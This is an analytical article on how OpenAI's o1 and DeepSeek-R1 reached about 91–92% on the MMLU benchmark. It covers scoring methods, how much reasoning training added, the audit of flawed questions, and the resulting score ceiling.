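# How OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 Saturated the MMLU Benchmark

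## What MMLU measures and where scores stood before reasoning models

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice test for language models. It has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, one of which is marked correct. US researchers published the test in September 2020, and for the next four years almost every developer of a large language model reported a score on it.

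OpenAI's o1 scored about 92% on MMLU in late 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 scored about 91% in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, a new type of language model trained through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Many people took the two results as a sign of saturation, the state in which leading models score so high and so close together that a test no longer separates them. A high score does not by itself establish saturation, nor does it show that a model has reached the highest score the answer key allows or that the test is no longer useful. Interpreting these results also requires knowing what the questions ask, how developers turn answers into a percentage, and how high scores already were before o1.

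### Construction

Within a year, language models outscored people on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, and they matched people on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) argued that such tests missed most of what models had been learning from Wikipedia, thousands of books and many websites. Its own test, MMLU, was meant to cover subjects that people have to study.

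Graduate and undergraduate students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources. These included practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination, material for undergraduate courses, and quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press textbooks. Some fields are split into separate subjects by level, such as high school psychology and professional psychology. Five questions in each subject serve as examples to show to a model, 1,540 form a validation set for adjusting settings, and the rest make up the test. The paper reports 14,079 test questions, while the version in general use has 14,042. Each subject has at least 100 test questions.

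One college biology question in MMLU describes a population in which 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a fully recessive allele. The task is to find the proportion of people who carry the allele but should not develop the cancer, assuming Hardy-Weinberg equilibrium (a standard model of how gene variants are distributed in a population). The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. People with the disease have two copies of the allele, so if its frequency is q, then q² = 1/400 and q = 1/20. The other variant has frequency 19/20. Carriers have one copy of each, so their share is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20 = 38/400. A student who forgets the factor of two gets 19/400, and one who confuses the allele's frequency with the share of carriers gets 20/400. Answering correctly requires remembering a formula and then working through three or four steps.

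Not every question is this sound. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that 6.49% have some defect.

Using free online sources also risks contamination, which means that test questions or answers appear in a model's training data. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues looked for it in GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model. If GPT-3 had memorised the questions, their wording should have been highly predictable to it and its answers should have been accurate. Across subjects, the correlation between predictability and accuracy was negative (−0.43 without examples in the prompt, −0.56 with them). This is decent evidence that GPT-3 had not memorised the questions, but it has little bearing on later models, whose developers gathered their training text after the test had gone online.

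### Scoring

The headline score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. It usually weights every question equally, so subjects with more questions affect it more. Professional law has 1,534 questions, or 10.9% of the test, about as many as fifteen of the smallest subjects combined. A ten-point improvement in professional law alone raises the overall score by 1.1 points, while the same improvement in a 100-question subject raises it by 0.07. If every subject had equal weight, either improvement would raise the score by 0.18.

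How a model should give its answer is less settled. In the original method, called five-shot prompting, the prompt names the subject, gives five example questions with their correct letters, and ends with the new question and the word "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the scoring program takes whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest. The examples show no working, and the model has no room to write any before it answers.

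OpenAI later moved to zero-shot chain of thought, in which the prompt contains a simple instruction to solve the question, with no examples, and the model writes out its reasoning before choosing a letter. In the notes to *simple-evals* (2024), the code library behind its published scores, OpenAI described prompts with examples as a holdover from testing base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions. It considered the newer method closer to how people use a model.

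Scores from the two methods are not interchangeable, since they measure somewhat different things. Picking a letter at once rewards what a model can recall or work out in a single step. Writing first allows it to calculate, which matters for a question like the one on carriers, but it also creates new ways to fail, such as arguing itself out of a correct first impression. Meta, the developer of the Llama models, printed results from both methods in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024):

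| Model | Five-shot, letter only (%) | Zero-shot chain of thought (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.4 | 73.0 | +3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.6 | 86.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 87.3 | 88.6 | +1.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 76.9 | 79.9 | +3.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70.7 | 69.8 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 85.1 | 85.4 | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 88.7 | −0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9 | 88.3 | −1.6 |

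The newer method's effect on scores ranges from a gain of 3.6 points to a loss of 1.6, so there is no fixed difference to subtract, and scores cannot be converted between the columns.

Even with the five-shot method, a model's score can change by about 15 points depending on the software used to run the test. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, by Hugging Face, a company that hosts and ranks AI models, compares three programs for running MMLU on Meta's earlier model LLaMA-65B. The original code, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters, gave 63.6%. Stanford University's program, which requires the model to produce the letter as text, gave 63.7%. A third program, which compares the probabilities of the full answers, including both letter and wording, gave 48.8%. The third program also placed a rival model, Falcon-40B, above LLaMA-65B, although Falcon-40B scored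 well below it on the other two.

Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, then tested 25 models with five-shot prompts that were as uniform as possible. Many results fell within a point or so of the developers' own figures, but Claude 2.1 scored 73.5% rather than 78.5%, and GPT-4 scored 82.4% rather than 86.4%. The researchers could not make the prompts completely uniform. Claude 3, for instance, replied in full sentences until they added an instruction to give a single letter. A difference of two or three points between scores from different companies may therefore come from how the models were tested rather than from the models themselves.

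### Human reference scores

Blind guessing yields 25%. A test-taker who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest should score k + (1 − k)/4, so low scores overstate how much the test-taker knows. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the questions to workers with no special training on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The workers scored 34.5%, which by the formula is equivalent to knowing about one answer in eight.

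The figure that developers quote most often, 89.8% for experts, is a rough estimate; no group of experts took the test. Where questions came from existing exams, the researchers looked for the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, who does better than 95% of those taking the exam. For professional medicine, they used the figure for the US medical licensing exams, which is around 87%. Where they could find no such figure, they made "an educated guess". The overall estimate represents strong candidates each answering only in their own field, so no single person is likely to match it across all 57 subjects. It is also not an upper limit, since 5% of candidates do better than the 95th percentile.

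### Scores from 2020 to mid-2024

GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 with five examples in the prompt, while smaller versions of the model did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller system with extra training on other question sets, scored 48.9%. GPT-3's results were uneven across subjects, with 69% in US foreign policy but 26% in college chemistry. Nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation, and it scored higher in college medicine (47.4%) than in elementary mathematics (29.9%). Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that it had learned facts more readily than procedures. For example, GPT-3 could state the order of operations in arithmetic but still get (1 + 1) × 2 wrong.

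Scores then rose faster than forecasters had expected. They had predicted a best score of 63.4% for June 2023, but Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), reached 67.6% more than a year earlier and passed 90% in four subjects. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave GPT-4's score as 86.4%. The best earlier result it listed was 75.2%, from Google's Flan-PaLM. All these were five-shot scores, so the rise of more than 42 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is far too large for differences in testing to explain.

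The first reported score above 90% came in December 2023, a year before the full version of o1. Google announced in *Gemini* (2023) that its largest model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04% and was the first to exceed the expert figure. Google used an unusual method that it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model wrote 32 separate chains of thought for each question. Google counted the most common answer if enough of the 32 agreed, and otherwise used the answer the model gave without a chain of thought. Google set the agreement threshold on the validation questions, not on the test itself.

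Nearly all of the gain came from the switching. Gemini Ultra scored 84.0% when it answered directly, 85.0% when it always used the majority answer from the 32 chains, and 90.0% when the program chose between the two. It follows that using the majority answer where the chains agreed added six points to the direct score, and using the direct answer where they disagreed added five points to the majority score. Written reasoning therefore helped Gemini Ultra on some questions and hurt it almost as much on others. GPT-4 rose from 84.2% to 87.3% with the same method, but the simple majority alone produced the whole gain.

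Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04%, which used 32 chains, with GPT-4's five-shot score of 86.4%, and Mai and Liang rightly objected that this was not a controlled comparison. GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% when both models used five-shot prompts, while Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% when both used 32 chains. Google published all four scores but based its announcement on the comparison that mixed the two methods. Gemini Ultra's lead over human experts was only 0.24 points, or 34 questions. That is about the same as the standard error of a 90% score on a test of this length, √(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,042), or 0.25 points, and the expert figure also involved some guesswork. Gemini Ultra's result still counts as the first report of 90%, but it is not closely comparable to pass@1 scores, which are common for reasoning models and measure the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try,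 often averaged over several tries.

By the summer of 2024, several companies had models that scored just below that level without any such technique. With zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 88.7%, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 88.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 88.3%. First and third place were 0.4 points, or 56 questions, apart, and with five-shot prompts Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first instead of last. Scores varied more than this between releases of a single model. OpenAI listed GPT-4o at 87.2% for the May 2024 version, 88.7% for August and 85.7% for November.

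Some in the field were already calling MMLU saturated by then. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a post introducing a harder set of tests, used the word for any benchmark on which models reach baseline human performance. By the expert estimate, Gemini Ultra had met that standard in 2023. A stricter standard is that the benchmark can no longer distinguish the leading models, and in the summer of 2024 it was still unclear whether MMLU had reached that point. The top three models were within half a point of each other, but they scored only 88% or 89%, so a better model might still have scored clearly higher.

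## What o1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored, and what reasoning added

OpenAI's o1 scored clearly higher than the models that had reached 88% or 89% in the summer of 2024. It led GPT-4o by between three and four points. However, OpenAI's documents give different scores for o1, and one appears to contain a mistake.

### o1's score

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024, and published results for the unfinished o1 alongside it. The results table in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) lists MMLU scores of 92.3% for o1-preview and 90.8% for o1. The lower score for o1 is odd because the same table shows it far ahead of o1-preview in mathematics.

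The announcement almost certainly swapped the two models' MMLU scores. A second post from that day, *OpenAI o1-mini* (2024), lists 92.3% for the model that scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 90.8% for the model that scored 73.3%. The announcement gives those GPQA scores to o1 and o1-preview respectively, so the 92.3% must belong to o1. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (2024), released with the full model on December 5, also gives o1 92.3% and o1-preview 90.8%. Anyone who took o1's MMLU score from the announcement would conclude that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had tied.

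*OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) reports a third figure, 91.8%, for a version of o1 dated December 17. OpenAI described this version as newly "post-trained", meaning that it had changed the later stages of training, so the difference of half a point, or 70 questions, may reflect a change in the model. Compared with the September results, this version also scored lower on GPQA Diamond (75.7% against 77.3%) but higher on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high school students (79.2% against 74.4%). OpenAI used 91.8% in its later comparisons, and DeepSeek used it too, so it is the better figure to compare with R1's.

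OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects. For the system card, professional translators put the test into 14 other languages, and o1's lead over GPT-4o ranged from about 5 points in French to 13.4 in Yoruba, compared with 3.6 in English. The lead was smaller in English mainly because GPT-4o made fewer errors there to begin with. By OpenAI's figures, o1 made 32% fewer errors than GPT-4o in English and between 31% and 40% fewer in each of the other languages.

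### DeepSeek-R1's score

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and reported an MMLU score of 90.8%. It described its testing method in the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek used OpenAI's simple-evals prompts, so R1 received the same kind of instructions as o1. Each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) long, which left ample room for a chain of thought.

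DeepSeek set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0.6. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely token, and DeepSeek found that this made long answers more repetitive and scores more variable between versions of the model. With randomness, a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so DeepSeek typically collected between 4 and 64 answers per question, depending on the size of the test, and averaged their scores to get pass@1. If three answers out of four are correct, the question counts as 0.75.

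DeepSeek did not test o1 itself. Access to the model was difficult from mainland China, so DeepSeek copied o1's results from OpenAI's reports.

R1's score is easier to interpret because DeepSeek published results from several stages of the model's development. R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained on web pages and e-books. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the later stages, including three intermediate versions called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

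| Model | Training after V3-Base | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | None | 87.1 |
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only, with rewards for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic | 88.8 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning | 89.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 91.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | Supervised training on both reasoning and other tasks, such as writing | 91.0 |
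| R1 | More reinforcement learning, with added rewards for helpful and harmless answers | 90.8 |

R1-Zero is a separate model built on the same base, while the three Dev versions are intermediate stages of R1. Training after V3-Base raised the score by only 3.7 points, from 87.1% to 90.8%. The comparison is rough because a base model usually needs example questions in the prompt, and R1 had none.

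The largest single rise in the MMLU score, 2.1 points, came between Dev1 and Dev2, when DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to reasoning. The same step raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. Over the last two stages, the MMLU score fell by 0.4 points, but the score on ArenaHard, which tests answers to open-ended requests, rose from 73.2% to 92.3%.

R1-Zero scored higher than the finished R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions (75.8% against 71.5%), but two points lower on MMLU. It was also much worse at following instructions about answer format, which may partly explain its lower MMLU score.

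### R1 compared with V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a better baseline than V3-Base. It was trained from the same base model as R1 and can follow instructions, but it is not a reasoning model. DeepSeek tested V3 and R1 on MMLU with the simple-evals prompts, which ask for a chain of thought, so the comparison measures what R1's training added to the shorter reasoning V3 could already write when asked.

The table below gives DeepSeek's scores for the two models and the share of V3's errors that R1 eliminated. On MMLU, the error rate fell from 11.5% to 9.2%, a reduction of one fifth. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, MATH-500 contains competition math problems, and SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts without multiple-choice options.

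| Test | V3 (%) | R1 (%) | Gain (points) | Reduction in errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all subjects | 88.5 | 90.8 | 2.3 | 20 |
| MMLU, science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 92.5 | 95.3 | 2.8 | 37 |
| MMLU, humanities | 83.7 | 86.5 | 2.8 | 17 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 91.4 | 93.1 | 1.7 | 20 |
| MMLU, other | 89.3 | 90.5 | 1.2 | 11 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.9 | 84.0 | 8.1 | 34 |
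| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 12.4 | 30 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 7.1 | 72 |
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 40.6 | 67 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 5.2 | 7 |

R1's training greatly improved its results in competition mathematics, but it scored only 2.3 points higher than V3 on MMLU. DeepSeek says that MMLU is relatively easy and that V3 may already have been close to saturation on its STEM questions, leaving R1 little room to improve. Results on harder questions support this. On the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where V3 scored 84.2%, R1 gained 9.3 points.

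R1 eliminated 72% of V3's errors on MATH-500 but only 20% on MMLU, even though V3 had less room to improve on MATH-500, where it started at 90.2%. Limited room therefore can't fully explain the smaller gain on MMLU. Longer reasoning evidently does not correct most of the errors V3 made on MMLU. Some probably came from facts the model did not know, and others from flawed questions, on which a good answer can be marked wrong.

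R1 came close to saturating the STEM questions but still got 13.5% of the humanities questions wrong. Those questions make up about a third of MMLU, so they account for roughly half of R1's remaining errors. The humanities score rose by as many points as the STEM score, and DeepSeek wrote that the improvement outside STEM was a surprise. It suggested that a long chain of thought might help a model understand the question. A simpler reason may be that MMLU counts formal logic and professional law as humanities, and both often require several steps of argument.

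### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Models can score above 90% without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, scored 90.8%, the same as R1 and o1-preview. Two months later, GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (2025). Neither is a reasoning model, although both can write a short chain of thought when a prompt asks for one.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) describes two methods that produce different kinds of model. In unsupervised learning, a model learns from large amounts of text, which gives it a more accurate picture of the world. The other method trains a model to reason before it responds, which helps it with complex problems in science and logic. GPT-4.5 was an attempt to take unsupervised learning further.

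The small reasoning model o3-mini, from January 2025, shows the opposite pattern to GPT-4.5. Users can set it to low, medium or high effort, which changes how long it reasons. These are the scores that OpenAI published with simple-evals:

| Model | Reasoning model? | MMLU (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Yes | 91.8 | 75.7 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 90.8 | 69.5 | 62.5 |
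| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 86.9 | 77.2 | 13.8 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 85.9 | 74.9 | 13.4 |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 84.9 | 67.6 | 13.0 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 85.2 | 60.0 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 82.0 | 40.2 | 9.5 |

At high effort, o3-mini beat o1 by 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and by 13 on AIME 2024 (87.3% against 74.3%). On MMLU it scored 4.9 points below o1, and also below the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. This may be because o3-mini learned fewer facts in training. It answered far fewer questions correctly than o1 or GPT-4.5 on SimpleQA, which gives no answer options and requires little reasoning, so results depend mostly on facts learned in training.

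More reasoning did not make up for this. Raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 2.0 on MMLU and 0.8 on SimpleQA. A chain of thought can help a model combine facts or rule out a wrong option, but it rarely supplies a fact the model never learned.

OpenAI gave the same explanation for o1-mini, which it had trained mainly for STEM. It attributed the model's low MMLU score to a lack of "broad world knowledge" and compared its knowledge of dates, biographies and trivia to that of GPT-4o mini. When OpenAI released o3-mini (2025), it recommended the model for technical fields and said o1 had broader general knowledge.

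o1-mini scored 3.2 points higher on MMLU than GPT-4o mini, which had about as little factual knowledge. That gap is close to R1's 2.3-point gain over V3 and o1's lead of 3.1 to 3.6 points over GPT-4o. OpenAI's models may differ in other ways, so only the comparison of R1 with V3 comes close to isolating the effect of reasoning training. Still, all three comparisons suggest that reasoning training adds between two and four points to the MMLU score of a model with a given amount of knowledge. Models like GPT-4o and V3 already scored above 88%, so this gain was enough to take o1 and R1 past 90%, but it did not take o1-mini or o3-mini that far.

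### The gap between o1 and R1

In DeepSeek's comparison, o1 led R1 by 91.8% to 90.8%, or about 140 questions. Chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of this size. If the two scores are treated as independent samples of 14,042 questions, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.918 × 0.082 + 0.908 × 0.092) / 14,042] ≈ 0.0034,

or 0.34 points. The gap is about three times as large. Two equally good models would differ by this much, in one direction or the other, only about three times in 1,000.

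The calculation probably overstates the role of chance, since both models answered the same questions and likely missed many of the same ones. If their results were independent, one model would be right and the other wrong on about 16% of the questions. If that share were actually 8%, the standard error would fall to 0.24 points.

But the standard error reflects only chance in which questions are on the test, not differences in testing methods or model versions. OpenAI's own figures for o1 differ by half a point. Its figures for GPT-4.5, 90.8% in simple-evals and 89.6% in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), differ by more than the gap between o1 and R1. DeepSeek's results for o1 also appear to combine two versions of the model. The MMLU score is from the December 17 version, but the SimpleQA score of 47.0% matches the December 5 system card. OpenAI reported 42.6% on SimpleQA for the later version.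 The MMLU scores are therefore weak evidence that o1 was the better model.

If o1's lead on MMLU is real, it more likely comes from broader knowledge than from better reasoning. R1 matched o1 on the AIME 2024 math problems, with 79.8% against 79.2%, but trailed it by at least 12 points on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

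## How many MMLU questions are flawed, and what ceiling that sets

OpenAI's o1 got about 8% of MMLU questions wrong and DeepSeek-R1 about 9%, according to the benchmark's answer key. The key has mistakes, so some of those answers may have been right.

People began to publicise the mistakes in 2023. In *SmartGPT*, a video on the YouTube channel AI Explained, the host and the machine learning engineer Josh Stapleton described evaluating more than 120,000 answers from GPT models and finding MMLU questions with missing context, ambiguous options and wrong answers. One commenter in an online discussion of the video said that almost every dataset has such errors and guessed that 1% or 2% of MMLU's labels were wrong. No one had yet studied the errors systematically.

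### The audit

Gema and colleagues published two releases of their audit, both confusingly named MMLU-Redux. The first, from June 2024, covered 3,000 questions, 100 from each of 30 subjects, and more than 9% were flawed. The second, presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL in April 2025, covers 5,700 questions, 100 from each of the 57 subjects. The later paper still repeats the 9% figure, but its table lists 338 flawed questions, or 5.9% of the 5,700. The estimate for the whole of MMLU is a little higher, at 6.49%, because some of the largest subjects have many flaws.

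Fourteen of the paper's authors checked the questions by searching online for each one's source and comparing its answer with MMLU's, although they could overrule the source. If they couldn't find the source, they looked for evidence in places such as textbooks and government websites. They then considered, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, how many options were correct, and whether the correct option matched the answer key. They categorized each flawed question by the first problem they found. A question with both unclear wording and a wrong key therefore counts only as unclear, so the number of wrong keys may be somewhat higher than the audit's count.

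One econometrics question begins "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16", but doesn't include the equation. The answer key for a formal logic question marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as incorrect, although both mean "F and L and not C". For a virology question about preventing Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct is to send European and US army teams to West Africa, but the textbook quiz that the question came from gives a different answer.

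These judgements are more reliable in some subjects than in others. Gema and colleagues had three annotators judge five of the subjects and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for whether a question was flawed was 1.0 in formal logic and 0.95 in college chemistry, but 0.71 in logical fallacies, 0.67 in virology and 0.64 in human sexuality. If two annotators each flag 17 of 100 human sexuality questions, a kappa of 0.64 means that they disagree about ten questions, which is a lot given how few they flagged.

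*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) independently relabelled MMLU's high school mathematics questions and compared 100 of its labels with those in MMLU-Redux. They differed on one question, where an MMLU-Redux annotator had replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one. MMLU-Redux had recorded no other flaws in that subject.

### Where the flaws are

The table gives the estimated share of questions with each flaw, for the whole test and for four subjects that matter later on.

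| Flaw | All of MMLU (%) | Virology (%) | College chemistry (%) | Professional law (%) | Formal logic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear question | 2.47 | 14 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Unclear options | 0.44 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No correct option | 0.62 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Several correct options | 1.54 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
| Wrong key | 1.42 | 33 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6.49 | 57 | 25 | 18 | 13 |

The commenter's guess of 1% to 2% is about right for wrong answer keys. Most flaws are of other kinds, and unclear questions are the most common.

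Virology, the subject people usually quote, has by far the highest error rate, but it has only 166 questions and so contributes about 0.7 points of the overall 6.49% error rate. Professional law has 1,534 questions and contributes 2.0 points. Many of its questions don't specify a jurisdiction, and the auditors found that 11 in 100 had more than one correct option. They measured agreement for five subjects, but law was not one of them.

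Law also accounts for most of the uncertainty from sampling. If N is the number of questions in MMLU, Nₛ the number in subject s, and pₛ the share of flawed questions in the sample of 100, then the standard error of the total is

√[Σ (Nₛ/N)² × pₛ(1 − pₛ)/99 × (1 − 100/Nₛ)] ≈ 0.0048,

or about half a point. The last factor removes the error for subjects with exactly 100 questions, since the auditors checked them all. A 95% range for the total is roughly 5.5% to 7.4%, and nearly three quarters of the variance comes from law. Checking a few hundred more law questions would do more to improve the estimate than any other work of that size. The range leaves out disagreement between annotators, so the real uncertainty is larger.

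### Calculating the ceiling

The ceiling is the score that a solver with perfect knowledge would get against the existing key. It lies between 93.5% and 98.6%, depending on how the solver fares on the flawed questions. The lower figure (100 − 6.49) assumes that the solver loses all of them, although it would have a fair chance of choosing the recorded answer when two options are correct, and some unclear questions may be clear enough to answer. The higher figure assumes that it loses only the questions with a wrong key, which requires it to match the key even where no option is correct.

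A case between the two needs some assumptions. Suppose that the solver always loses on a wrong key, matches the key one time in four when no option is correct, and matches it half the time on every other kind of flawed question. It then loses

1.42 + 0.75 × 0.62 + 0.5 × (1.54 + 2.47 + 0.44) ≈ 4.1 points

and scores 95.9%. The least certain assumption concerns unclear questions and options. If the solver matched the key on only a quarter of them, the ceiling would be 95.2%, and if it matched the key on all of them, 97.3%. Something around 96% seems a reasonable single figure.

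| What a perfect solver loses | Ceiling (%) | o1 below ceiling (points) | R1 below ceiling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flawed question | 93.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Some flawed questions, as above | 95.9 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Only questions with a wrong key | 98.6 | 6.3 | 7.8 |

These figures use o1's score of 92.3% and R1's of 90.8%. Even if o1 was marked wrong on every flawed question, flaws would account for only 6.5 of the 7.7 points it lost. At least 1.2% of its answers, or about 170, were therefore real mistakes on sound questions. Allowing for sampling error, this minimum could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.2%. For the December 17 version of o1, which scored 91.8%, the minimum is 1.7%. In the middle case, a little under half of o1's errors would be real mistakes.

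So neither model had reached the ceiling on the whole test, though R1 came close in some areas. The next table applies the strictest assumption to each of MMLU's four subject groups.

| Subject group | Questions | Flawed (%) | Strict ceiling (%) | R1 (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 3,153 | 3.9 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 0.8 |
| Humanities | 4,705 | 8.5 | 91.5 | 86.5 | 5.0 |
| Social sciences | 3,077 | 3.8 | 96.2 | 93.1 | 3.1 |
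| Other | 3,107 | 8.7 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 0.8 |

In STEM, flawed questions could explain all but 0.8 points of R1's errors, which is consistent with DeepSeek's remark that its models were close to saturation there. In the humanities, they leave at least five points unexplained, although that group's ceiling has a standard error of about 1.3 points, again mostly because of law. R1's known mistakes are therefore concentrated in the humanities and social sciences. The result for the "other" group, which includes virology, is less clear because its gap is no bigger than its sampling error.

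In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) matched the audit's labels to MMLU's questions and also found a lower share of flawed questions in STEM (4.7%) than in other subjects (7.0%). Their figures differ slightly from the table's because they counted each matched question once rather than weighting subjects by size. Their result is not an independent check of the audit because they used its labels.

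### R1's score on MMLU-Redux

DeepSeek also tested R1 on MMLU-Redux, where it scored 92.9%. DeepSeek's supplement doesn't make clear which questions the score covers. If it covers only questions without flaws, it directly shows how often R1 is wrong when the answer key is right.

The supplement describes MMLU-Redux as the release with 5,700 questions. It also says that DeepSeek took its prompt format from WildEval's *ZeroEval*, a July 2024 testing framework that asks a model for its reasoning and answer in a fixed format. The dataset WildEval published with the framework that month has about 4,610 rows across all its tests, so it can't contain the later, 5,700-question release. DeepSeek may have used ZeroEval's format with questions from elsewhere, or it may have tested R1 on the smaller release and described the larger one.

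It's also unclear how DeepSeek treated the flawed questions. Gema and colleagues kept MMLU's original key and put their suggested corrections in a separate column, so users have to decide whether to drop, correct or keep the flawed questions. They have handled or described the dataset differently. EvalScope, another testing framework, uses corrected answers in its *MMLU-Redux*. In July 2026, *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* still described MMLU-Redux as 3,000 questions in 30 subjects with the original errors eliminated.

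R1's remaining 7.1% of errors mean different things in each case:

- If DeepSeek dropped or corrected the flawed questions, almost all of the 7.1% are R1's own mistakes. At the same rate, R1 would have made mistakes on about 6.6% of the full MMLU, and flaws would explain only 2.6 of the 9.2 points it lost.
- If DeepSeek used all 5,700 questions with the original key, the strict ceiling is 94.1%, and at least 1.2% of R1's answers were real mistakes.
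- If DeepSeek used all 3,000 questions of the first release with the original key, the strict ceiling is below 91%. R1 beat it by about two points, so it must have matched the key on some flawed questions.

Other models' scores are weak evidence that DeepSeek kept the flawed questions. V3 scored only 0.6 points higher on MMLU-Redux than on MMLU, and GPT-4o 0.8. If they had matched the answer key on flawed questions about as often as the solver in the middle case, dropping those questions should have raised their scores by three or four points. However, the prompts and the mix of subjects also differed between the two tests. R1's 92.9% is compatible with every ceiling in the first table, and the remaining 7.1% can't be assumed to be its error rate on clean questions.

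### A later score near the strict ceiling

*OpenAI Simple Evals*, a summary of OpenAI's published results, lists an MMLU score of 93.3% for o3, the successor to o1, at high effort. This is the newest result that bears on the ceiling, and it is only 0.2 points below the strict one. If o3 lost every flawed question, it missed only about 30 of the 13,130 or so sound ones, across 57 subjects. That is hard to believe of a model that missed about a sixth of the questions on GPQA. Sampling error could raise the strict ceiling by a point, but o3 would still need to be almost perfect on sound questions. It more likely matched the answer key on many flawed questions and missed more sound ones than the strict assumption allows.

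This makes 93.5% a poor estimate of the highest possible score. A better model could score higher with the same answer key. OpenAI has since stopped adding new models to its library, so the series has no scores showing how far above that later models would get.

### Rankings after correction

Gema and colleagues argued that the flaws also distort the ranking of models. They noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came 16th on all virology questions but first on the sound ones. This comparison overstates the change, because 16th place was among more than 50 models and first place was among ten. Within the same ten, Llama 3.1 405B moved from eighth place to a four-way tie for first. Only 43 of the sampled virology questions were sound, so each answer is worth 2.3 points, and three models missed the tie by one answer.

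The first release compared ten models on the same questions before and after removing the flawed ones. Its main example is Palmyra X v3, a model by the company Writer, which moved from fourth to first in virology. But Palmyra had tied with five other models at 56% on the full sample, so its fourth place meant little.

The audit's scores for GPT-4 in human sexuality also can't be right. They fall from 91% on all questions to 43% on the sound ones. A score of 91% on 131 questions means about 12 wrong answers, but 43% on the 83 sound questions in the sample means about 47. Removing questions can't add wrong answers, so the two scores must come from different sets of answers or from a processing error.

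The correction changes the scores. In the first release, GPT-4o's virology score rose from 56% to 91%. These single-subject comparisons are too small and too unreliable to show whether the correction would also change the ranking of the leading models on the whole test.

### Contamination

A model could exceed any of these ceilings by memorising the answer key, including its mistakes. A score clearly above 98.6% would be strong evidence of this, since the model would have to reproduce wrong answers from the key. o1, R1 and o3 don't score near that level, but this doesn't rule out contamination, because a model could have memorised only some of the questions.

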